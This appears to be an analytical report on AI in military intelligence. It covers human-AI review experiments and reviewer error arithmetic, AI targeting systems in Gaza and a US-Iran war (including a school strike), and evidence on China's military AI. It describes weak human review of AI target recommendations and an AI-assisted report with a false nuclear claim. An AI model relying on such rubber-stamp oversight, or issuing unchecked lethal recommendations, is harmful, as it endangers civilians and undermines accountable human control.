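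Experiments on intelligence analysis itself can be very small. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without AI support. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between the groups.

### When a person and an AI do worse than one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations so that results from unlike tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

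The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by an average of 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that was already better lowered performance to 0.54 below the AI alone. One set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues shows both patterns.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
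| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong times. This may explain a case described in an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in which fact-checkers who could see an AI's score for each statement did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

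The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as deciding whether a label is right. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. An analyst may therefore get more from an LLM by using it to help with drafting than by approving or rejecting its conclusions. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM assistants made people's forecasts more accurate.

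The studies Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed included doctors, students and online workers as participants, and the AI systems they tested are now at least three years old. With newer models, there may be more tasks where involving a person makes the result worse, unless reviewers have improved as well.

### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

Suppose a model labels 100 vehicles as either launchers or trucks and gets 90 right. A reviewer catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers:

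- The reviewer fixes 30% of 10 errors, which adds 3 correct answers.
- The reviewer spoils 5% of 90 correct answers, which removes 4.5.
- Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5% (90 + 3 − 4.5).

To improve accuracy, the reviewer must fix more than 4.5 of the 10 errors, a catch rate above 45%. In general, if the model's accuracy is *a* and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers, the catch rate must exceed *wa* / (1 − *a*). In the table, *w* is always 5%.

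| Model's accuracy | Errors per 100 cases | Catch rate needed to improve on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | More than 12% |
| 90% | 10 | More than 45% |
| 95% | 5 | More than 95% |
| 99% | 1 | Impossible |

With a 99% accurate model, the reviewer would overturn about five correct answers in every 100 and could fix at most one error. Reviewers therefore need to be slow to overturn a very accurate model. If the reviewer in the first example overturned only 2% of correct answers, accuracy would rise to 91.2%, even with the same 30% catch rate.

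### Why review may still be worth having

Accuracy counts every error equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose the three errors that the reviewer caught were trucks labelled as launchers, and a crew would otherwise have fired on their drivers. Suppose also that the answers the reviewer wrongly overturned had identified real launchers, and each mistake delayed a strike by an hour. Review then does more good than harm if preventing one wrong strike is worth more than avoiding 1.5 one-hour delays (4.5 ÷ 3).

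In warning intelligence, by contrast, one wrongly dismissed alert may matter more than many harmless corrections. An agency therefore needs to record which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many. The Israeli participants' reluctance in high-damage scenarios is encouraging because they were most careful where a mistake would do the most harm, although caution can also lead people to reject sound advice.

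*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than people, it is unclear why a person should take part, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Those reasons matter a lot in intelligence. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government analyst writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that analysts must remain responsible for their assessments and accountable to decision-makers. A minister can question an analyst about a judgement, and an inquiry can ask what the analyst knew at the time. But an officer who approves hundreds of outputs a day can hardly answer for each of them, so accountability also requires enough time to check them.

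### Ways to improve review

Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that it doesn't influence them. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and some still switched to wrong advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the precaution helped. The precaution has better support from studies that keep the two judgements separate and combine them statistically. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) calls the gains from that method well documented. But the reviewer must do the whole task, so the method saves no time. An agency could reserve it for dangerous cases and a random sample of the rest.

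Managers can also plant known errors in the work and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This gives reviewers fast feedback, which real assessments rarely provide. Berger and colleagues offer indirect evidence that feedback helps. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis included feedback on whether answers were right. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the true effect could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

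Planted errors also let an agency measure its reviewers' catch rate, if it plants enough of them. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 has caught 30%, but their true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, so the agency can't tell whether they meet the 45% needed in the earlier example. If the reviewer catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%, and the agency can be fairly sure that the reviewer is lowering accuracy. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before release.

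A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on the rule for disagreements. Take two reviewers with the catch and overturn rates of the first example, whose mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can overturn the model | 5.1 of 10 | 8.8 of 90 | 86.3% |
| Both must agree to overturn it | 0.9 of 10 | 0.2 of 90 | 90.7% |

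The second rule is more accurate but lets nine in ten errors through. For a strike, an agency could let either reviewer stop the process but require both to agree before changing the label. A second reviewer helps less if both have the same blind spots or if the second defers to the first, so the second shouldn't see the first one's verdict or rank.

Limits on cases per hour are meant to give reviewers enough time to check each case. If a reviewer needs 40 minutes to trace a draft's claims to their sources, an eight-hour shift has room for 12 drafts. A manager who assigns 60 forces the reviewer to skip most of the checks. The evidence on workload suggests that a limit would help, but the aircraft and FactSet studies did not test one. An agency could plant errors in drafts and test how fast reviewers can work before they start to miss more of them. It would also have to decide what to do with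 cases above the limit, such as holding them in a queue or releasing them labeled as unchecked.

Software can show reviewers its sources, an explanation of its answer, or both. The case for showing sources is stronger, because an LLM can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. McMahon uses the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. If an AI tool reports only that the suspect drove "evasively", the reviewer cannot tell whether the facts support that word. A reviewer who can read the original report might decide that the driver was lost.

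The evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, but they reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel and may work better with feedback. Sources help only if people open them, which an agency can measure using the design in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Participants in that study worked through eight tasks with an assistant that was right half the time. The researchers varied the explanations and sources and recorded whether participants clicked on the sources.

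### Loss of skill among junior analysts

All these remedies depend on reviewers knowing the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Analysts have traditionally learned the work by doing routine tasks, such as counting vehicles and summarising reports, that agencies now give to machines.

Medicine provides some evidence that skills can fade. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After working with AI that helped them detect abnormalities, the doctors found them less often without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI partly caused it. Other changes over the same period may also have contributed. The doctors already had this skill before they used AI. A new analyst who always works with AI may never develop the equivalent skill, and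 the study doesn't show how likely that is.

Warnings that AI could erode intelligence analysts' skills are mostly informed opinion, and none of the three sources cited here measured such a loss. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative AI could become a "crutch" and reduce analysts' ability to think for themselves. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, sees the analyst's job shifting towards finding the machine's errors and asks how agencies can avoid deskilling. Pfaff worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that develop judgement.

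The experiments suggest that analysts who become worse at the underlying work may defer to the machine more often and overrule it at the wrong times, like the people who judged hotel reviews. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice question wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

An agency could test this by having half of its new analysts, chosen at random, work without AI for their first six months. It could then have both groups write the same assessment unaided and review the same machine drafts containing planted errors. Analysts who had spent six months correcting an LLM might write weaker assessments but catch more of the planted errors, because they would know better where its drafts tend to go wrong.

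## Machine analysis in targeting: Gaza and Iran

Review matters most in targeting, where a missed error can kill people within minutes. The two best-documented cases are Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Neither military has published error rates for the targeting software it used. The evidence comes from officials' speeches, leaked documents and people who spoke to journalists, often anonymously.

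### From detection to strike

A strike involves seven tasks. Staff may do several at once or return to an earlier one, and software can contribute to all of them.

| Task | What staff need to know | What software can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Is there anything here worth a closer look? | Boxes around objects in images, or patterns in phone and radio data |
| Identifying | What is it, and is it a lawful target? | A label and a score |
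| Locating | Where exactly is it, and is it still there? | Coordinates from an image or a signal |
| Estimating civilian harm | Who else is in or near it? | An estimate of how many people remain in a building |
| Matching a weapon | Which aircraft and munition would do the job with least damage? | A ranked list of options |
| Approving | Should the strike go ahead? | A queue of cases with a summary of each |
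| Assessing damage | What did the strike hit, and whom did it kill? | A comparison of images from before and after |

According to CSIS, a user of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System (MSS) can do most of this on one screen. Israel has similar tools. Bloomberg reported before the Gaza war that a program called Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule, reducing hours of preparation to minutes. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that another algorithm estimates how many civilians are still in a building and displays the estimate as green, yellow or red.

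Errors in the earlier tasks carry into the later ones. If a database lists a school as a barracks, planners choose a weapon that will destroy a barracks, and the estimate of civilian harm is based on the assumption that the building is full of soldiers. The officer who approves the strike then sees several entries that agree only because they all rest on the same mistake.

Armed forces distinguish between deliberate targeting, in which staff build a list of mostly fixed sites over weeks or years, and dynamic targeting, in which forces attack something they have just found, such as a launcher on a road. Fast analysis helps most with dynamic targets. When a force carries out many strikes on the first day of a war, the number may be due more to the targets staff had already listed than to the speed of its software.

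### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings, equipment and other sites for attack. A human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on.

The best-known figures for the Gospel's output come from Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023. He said that in the war of May 2021, the targeting division that uses the Gospel produced 100 targets a day, half of which the military attacked. Before that, he said, the division had produced 50 a year in Gaza. Over the 11-day war, 100 a day would mean about 1,100 targets and 550 attacks, but NPR reported that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck came from the Gospel. Both could be right if Kohavi was describing the whole division's output, since it also has hundreds of human staff.

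An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but none of the sites that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded those records. A model trained this way has little basis for learning what a harmless building looks like. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed the problem.

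Evidence about Lavender, a database of people, comes mainly from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with the Guardian in 2024. By their account, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right 90% of the time. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, adding only a "stamp of approval". +972 also reported that the military routinely accepted the deaths of 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant, and often attacked the men at home with their families.

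If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. That number is only an illustration, because outsiders do not know how the military drew the sample, how it determined which identifications were correct, or how many of the listed men it attacked. The 90% figure also covers only whether a man belonged to an armed group, not whether he was in the house when the bomb fell or who was with him.

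At 20 seconds each, 90 reviews take only half an hour, so the number of targets Lavender produced doesn't by itself explain such short reviews. The officer may have had other duties or stopped expecting the check to change anything, which would fit the research on automation bias. Several sources also described heavy pressure to produce more targets.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

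The dispute is partly about what to call the software and partly about what officers do in practice. On practice, both accounts could be partly true, because a very short examination can still satisfy a rule that requires an independent one. Timestamps from the review system would show how long officers took, but the military has not released them.

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had been training a large language model on a vast collection of intercepted Arabic conversations. It was unclear whether the unit had put the model into use. Such training could help the model interpret spoken dialects, but it could still invent a link between two people, and an analyst would have to return to the original calls to catch the error.

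The New York Times reported in April 2025 that an AI audio tool had helped locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari from his phone calls. Israeli strikes killed him and more than 125 civilians. The software apparently helped find the right man, so a test of its accuracy would have counted this as a success. The civilian deaths resulted from the decision to bomb his location with those weapons.

Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, obtained internal documents in 2026 about Server in the Sky, software that runs on board Hermes drones. It classifies targets as the drone films them and determines whether to send the information to commanders or ground troops. The documents are stronger evidence of what the designers intended than testimony is, but they do not show how often the software classified targets correctly over Gaza.

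### How the United States used MSS against Iran

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports remarks that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made at a Palantir conference on 12 March. He said staff used MSS in the Iran war to identify the unit best placed to strike each target and to generate plans that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

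The Washington Post reported that MSS, which still ran on Claude at the time, helped suggest, locate and prioritise targets. AFP reported in June that a legal briefing showed xAI's Grok had also helped guide strikes. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it used AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions. That statement does not show how closely they checked the software's output before approving strikes.

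### The first 1,000 targets

Accounts of the war often cite more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS writes that MSS helped the United States strike that many, a tenfold increase on what had been possible before, but gives no source for either number. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It would be odd if the number of targets suggested matched the number struck, especially as planners already had lists to work from. Either CSIS or The Decoder may have misreported strikes as suggestions, or the reverse.

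No public source gives the number of targets chosen before the war, but it was probably large. A 24 July letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says officials had developed possible Iranian targets over several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

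The pace of later strikes also suggests a prepared list. Bloomberg reported about 5,000 targets in the first ten days, and a White House tally of 8 April put the total above 13,000 after 38 days. Taking 1,000 for the first day, the averages are:

- **Day 1:** 1,000 targets
- **Days 2 to 10:** about 440 a day (4,000 ÷ 9)
- **Days 11 to 38:** about 290 a day (8,000 ÷ 28)

The rate of strikes fell by about 70%. If fast analysis had determined the rate, it should have held steady or risen as staff gained practice. Munitions shortages, a dwindling supply of targets or political decisions could each explain the drop, but in each case something other than analysis was limiting the number of strikes.

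Even for targets chosen before the war, planners may have used MSS to build the list, update it, or assign aircraft on the day of the attack. To work out how much AI sped up the process, we would need an estimate of how long the same staff would have taken without MSS, and the Pentagon has not published one. The evidence supports the claim that MSS helped with a very large opening attack, but not that AI made the attack ten times larger.

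### Where the speed and staffing claims come from

The other figures that officials and analysts quote come from a handful of remarks and exercises.

| Claim | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain from computer vision | An anonymous NGA official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* | Speed of targeting, not accuracy |
| A further fivefold gain from LLMs | The same official | Speed of targeting, not accuracy |
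| 20 people matching a cell of 2,000 | An assessment of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023–24 | Staff in the targeting cell |
| Hours reduced to minutes | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA director, in 2025 | One unit's timeline in one exercise |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Whitworth, describing an Army goal | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target |

The tenfold and fivefold gains seem to refer to targets processed. Earlier reporting put the rate at under 100 a day without computer vision, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once LLMs were added. An air force that can process 5,000 targets a day cannot necessarily strike that many, so CSIS may have applied a processing figure to strikes when it claimed a tenfold increase.

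The staffing comparison has a clearer origin. The 2,000 people worked in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the assessment CSIS quotes, the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with roughly 20 people. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Whitworth says the corps matched and even exceeded it, using both NGA's imagery models and MSS. Neither account defines performance or gives the share of targets the teams identified correctly.

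The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was running an exercise with 20 more years of improvements in networks, sensors and data storage. The accounts leave out people outside the cell who labelled images, maintained the software or supplied intelligence. The corps may well have saved a great deal of labour, but these numbers are not enough to attribute a hundredfold gain to AI.

Whitworth's figure of 1,000 an hour was what Army leaders wanted units to achieve, and it includes targets that are dismissed. A unit that looked at 1,000 vehicles in an hour and correctly rejected 990 would meet the goal with ten targets left. Later accounts that describe 1,000 strikes or target packages an hour wrongly present this goal as an existing capability.

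Army leaders cite rivals as one reason for the hurry. Lieutenant General Michelle Schmidt, the Army's intelligence chief, said the service must see, understand, decide and act faster than any potential threat, according to ExecutiveGov. Speed can be decisive against a launcher that will fire in five minutes, but it matters much less against a building that has stood for years.

### How long a reviewer has

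The time available for each recommendation is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of recommendations. This example assumes that ten reviewers are on duty around the clock and do nothing else, and that one person reviews each recommendation.

| Recommendations | Reviewer time available | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 14,400 minutes (10 × 1,440) | 14.4 minutes |
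| 1,000 an hour | 600 minutes (10 × 60) | 36 seconds |

At the hourly rate, requiring two people to review every case would leave each of them 18 seconds per case. Giving every case 14.4 minutes would take 240 reviewers on duty at once. The cases are recommendations rather than strikes, and most could be easy to dismiss. If reviewers rejected 900 out of 1,000 in ten seconds each, they would have 4.5 minutes for each of the other 100.

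Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in a fresh image is a launcher, but probably not to find out what a building is used for, which could require comparing several years of images, searching local websites and asking another agency. A list prepared over the 30 days before a war should leave more time, giving the same ten reviewers 7.2 hours for each of 1,000 targets. But extra time helps only if someone uses it to check again. A school in southern Iran had stood on a supposedly military site for about ten years.

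### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that the US military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that the military was attacking a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base at the time and had created the target coordinates from old information.

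Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base sharing a compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An analyst flagged the changes in 2019.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays a CNN report, says the analyst's note made no difference because it was in a separate intelligence tool, not in the official database that staff used to build the strike list. Harici, a Turkish news site and a weaker source, adds that analysts prioritized updating records on moving targets and immediate threats, and left fixed sites for later.

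The targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they hurried to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to another CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the delay since then reflected failures going back years. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings, although the military had evidence of the strike on the school almost immediately. By October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according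 to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes.

Nearly all accounts of the Iran school strike agree that outdated data was a cause, but they differ on AI's role. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited anonymous sources for that claim. In October, The Straits Times cited a Bloomberg News investigation, which reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Outsiders cannot check that finding until the Pentagon publishes its report. MARS, one of the two databases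 that supplied the old intelligence, is AI-powered, but an outdated record in it is not evidence that a model selected the school.

### Errors in AI output

A less deadly case has a clearer link to AI. In September 2026 CNN reported, again citing unnamed sources, that US Special Operations Command had used AI that spring to help produce an intelligence report, which wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when human review caught the error, just in time. The false claim had already passed whatever checks came before the report's release.

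Published accuracy figures for Maven are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the models' accuracy fell below 30%. NGA later claimed human-level performance without giving test results.

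Livingstone also quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate describes recall, but a commander who wants to protect civilians mainly needs to know precision, which the Pentagon figures do not give separately.

### Fewer civilian deaths, or more strikes

Supporters argue that better analysis can spare civilians. Software could compare every old target record with the latest image and flag a new fence, a playground or a separate entrance. It could also connect an analyst's note to the relevant target. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency told a conference that disconnected systems still leave valuable intelligence out of reach, according to ExecutiveGov. That kind of gap had terrible results in Minab. If MSS saves staff hours of gathering data, they could use that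 time to check who lives near a target.

Critics answer that commanders will use the saved time to strike more. Semafor notes that automation raises the possible volume of strikes, so it could repeat deadly errors on a large scale. Gaza offers some evidence that strikes increase. The Israeli air force ran out of targets in 2014 and 2021, which limited its bombing, and AI tools helped to remove that limit. From October to mid-December 2023, the military struck more than 22,000 targets, at more than twice the daily rate of 2021.

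Software did not cause all of that increase. Israel's war aims changed after the Hamas attack, and an official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told the Guardian that Israel now seemed to be targeting the homes of junior operatives, which it had not done before. Leaders chose to widen the campaign, and the tools made that practical. A military that kept its old limits on whom it attacked might have used the same tools to bomb more selectively.

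Both effects can occur together. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, or 200 in total. With AI, the average falls to one, but the air force makes 300 strikes and kills 300 civilians, 100 more than before. Supporters could reply that the extra strikes shortened the war and prevented later deaths, which might be true but would need separate evidence.

The Gaza evidence favours the critics on volume, while the claim that AI makes each strike safer remains largely untested in public. To settle the question, researchers would need records that both militaries probably hold:

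- the number of recommendations, how many reviewers rejected and why, and how long each review took
- the share of struck targets that were on a list before the software was available
- strikes that commanders cancelled or changed because AI analysis revealed civilians
- civilian deaths per strike, separated by type of target, weapon and rules of engagement
- the age of the intelligence behind each target on the day of the strike

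The most useful comparison would be between similar units that received MSS at different times and fought under the same rules. Supporters would have a strong case if civilian deaths per strike fell in the units with MSS and the number of strikes stayed level, while critics would have one if strikes rose faster than deaths per strike fell. Independent investigators would have to help count the dead, because a military that has recorded a school as part of a base may also record the people killed there as combatants.

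## Judging how far rival states have got

The US Army's intelligence chief wants the service to act faster than any potential threat, but its leaders can only judge whether it does if they know how fast rivals can act. Outsiders see very little of this directly, so they work from speeches, journals, contracts and parades. They can easily mistake a plan for a purchase, or a purchase for a working system.

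### From a prototype to a useful system

Suppose a rival navy wants software that finds US ships in satellite images. It has the capability once a research institute builds a detector that works on test images. The navy may then buy the detector, but it has not fielded it until a command centre uses it in real operations. That use is effective only if the command centre finds more ships, or raises fewer false alarms, than it did before.

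Counts that include early-stage systems can make a rival look far more advanced than it is. If 100 teams each build a prototype, the rival's navy might buy 30, put 15 into operation and get better results from six. An analyst who counts prototypes would report nearly 17 times as many systems as one who counts only those that improve results.

Some systems skip the contract stage. Officers can download an open-weight model for free, so an army may be using one that doesn't appear in any contract.

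### Ranking the evidence

The table starts with the weakest evidence that a military actually uses a system.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and doctrine | What leaders want and may fund | Whether anything works |
| Research papers and patents | What a team built or proposed | Whether the military bought it |
| Procurement notices | What a unit wants, or whom it chose to supply it | Whether the product arrived, worked or found users |
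| Exercises | Whether troops can operate the system in planned conditions | How it performs against a real enemy |
| Combat use | That forces have fielded it | How often it is right, unless someone releases the records |

The order would change for a question about a state's intentions, because doctrine is better evidence of those than a video of one drone strike.

States also hide their most advanced systems, so a lack of evidence may mean little. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a rival has fielded a system, and they then find no public trace of it. If a fielded system would leave a trace 20% of the time, the probability falls to 44%, but if it would leave one 80% of the time, the probability falls to 17%. (Both figures assume that an unfielded system leaves no trace.) Combat evidence for China is almost entirely missing because its forces have not fought a major war since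 1979.

### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanization provides modern weapons, and informatization connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization uses AI to interpret the data, speed up decisions and automate weapons. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces intelligentization's central place in PLA doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University.

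*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many of the articles discuss the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The reviewers found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics, but "only conceptual discussions" of using it to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines.

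That finding is now more than a year old, and the journals would probably not have described a secret system. A military parade in September 2025 displayed unmanned vehicles and aircraft that state media called highly intelligent. The parade proved that the hardware existed, but observers could not tell from it whether the software can recognise a target.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices give more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for software to predict how international events would develop. Another was for automatic matching of intelligence from several sources by target location, and a third was for a way to control more than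 80 airborne systems at once over distances above 200 miles. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, which would help China counter the US Navy.

Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this to mean they were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether any of the proposals led to a working product. The count of 9,000 also covers much more than intelligence analysis, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing. Other researchers would have trouble checking the work, because the notices are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

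CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. China's established defence firms won the most work, but newer suppliers and research institutes also played a large part. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one award. There were about a third as many awards as the 9,000 requests, but the share of requests that led to a contract could be different, because a single project can produce several notices and the two sets of documents may not cover the same projects.

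A signed contract may also be weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because an official who takes a bribe to approve a system has little reason to test it. A CSIS database lists over 100 senior PLA officers removed in recent purges, many of them over corruption in weapons buying.

### DeepSeek and generative AI for intelligence

The number of known cases drops sharply when the search is limited to generative AI for intelligence work. At Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military procurement records. Only three were likely cases of an organisation buying or seeking it for intelligence:

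- An unnamed military or defence-industry body wanted a model to analyse internet data, answer questions and write reports.
- A tender asked for software that would search online data for early signs of infectious disease.
- A state shipbuilding institute wanted tools for science and technology intelligence, including one that appeared to rely on OpenAI's software.

Haver lists another fifteen cases as plausible but unconfirmed, because the documents give too little detail about the models, the data or the purpose.

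Haver also counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in procurement records up to late May 2025. The earliest was from February, the month after the company released its R1 model. She concludes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly. Some references repeat the same documents, though, and none shows whether the models do intelligence work.

The evidence for intelligence use comes mainly from a supplier. TRS, a Chinese software company, claims to have built a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence and names the PLA's National Defense University as a customer. It reported about $3.4 million in revenue from its whole open-source intelligence business in 2024. Haver did not test such claims and warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The sale may well have happened, but the company's account includes no error rate and doesn't show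 whether analysts rely on the model's answers.

Patents describe more ambitious systems. In late 2024 a research institute owned by Norinco, a state arms maker, applied for a patent on a military LLM that would support every step of the intelligence cycle. Its training data would include reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite images. China granted the patent in May 2025, but an inventor can patent a design without showing that it improves intelligence work.

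Research papers at least report tests. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes work at a state-owned defence electronics company, where researchers used DeepSeek and Qwen models to write reports on simulated battles between a red and a blue side. Dividing the job into steps and giving the models tools for charts and calculations produced better reports than a simpler method. On one type of report, the best model's average score from three human judges rose from 6.4 out of 10 to 8.3. But accuracy made up only 30% of the score, while layout made up 20%. The data also came from a simulator, so they lacked the gaps and lies found in real reporting. The paper shows that the company's researchers can make an LLM write such reports, but gives no evidence that a PLA unit uses the method.

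### Satellite images from MizarVision

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to search satellite images for military equipment. Before the US war with Iran, it published pictures of American F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base, and during the war it tracked tanker aircraft and two aircraft carriers. The US State Department imposed sanctions on the company in May 2026, accusing it of helping Iran.

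Pictures a company publishes of aircraft its AI has found at a base are better evidence of capability than a press release, because anyone with other images of the same base can check whether the aircraft were there. But they are a poor guide to the AI's accuracy, because the company chooses which finds to publish and outsiders don't see the false alarms or the aircraft it missed. Large jets on open concrete are also much easier to find than a camouflaged launcher.

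MizarVision is not part of the PLA, although the Chinese government owns 5.5% of it. Its work makes it likely that the PLA could do the same with commercial images, but not that any PLA headquarters has bought its software. It's unclear where all the images came from. Chinese state media credited Planet Labs, an American satellite company, which denied that MizarVision was a customer.

Jing'an, another Chinese company, made the bolder claim that it had combined ship and flight data within days to track more than 100 US warships and dozens of aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, so tracking them may require little secret capability. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate the communications of US stealth aircraft, but one official was still worried about the intent.

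### What Chinese military writers complain about

American officials often describe China as catching up, while many Chinese specialists think their country is behind. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. He said on the Lawfare podcast that Chinese experts worry the gap with the United States may be widening.

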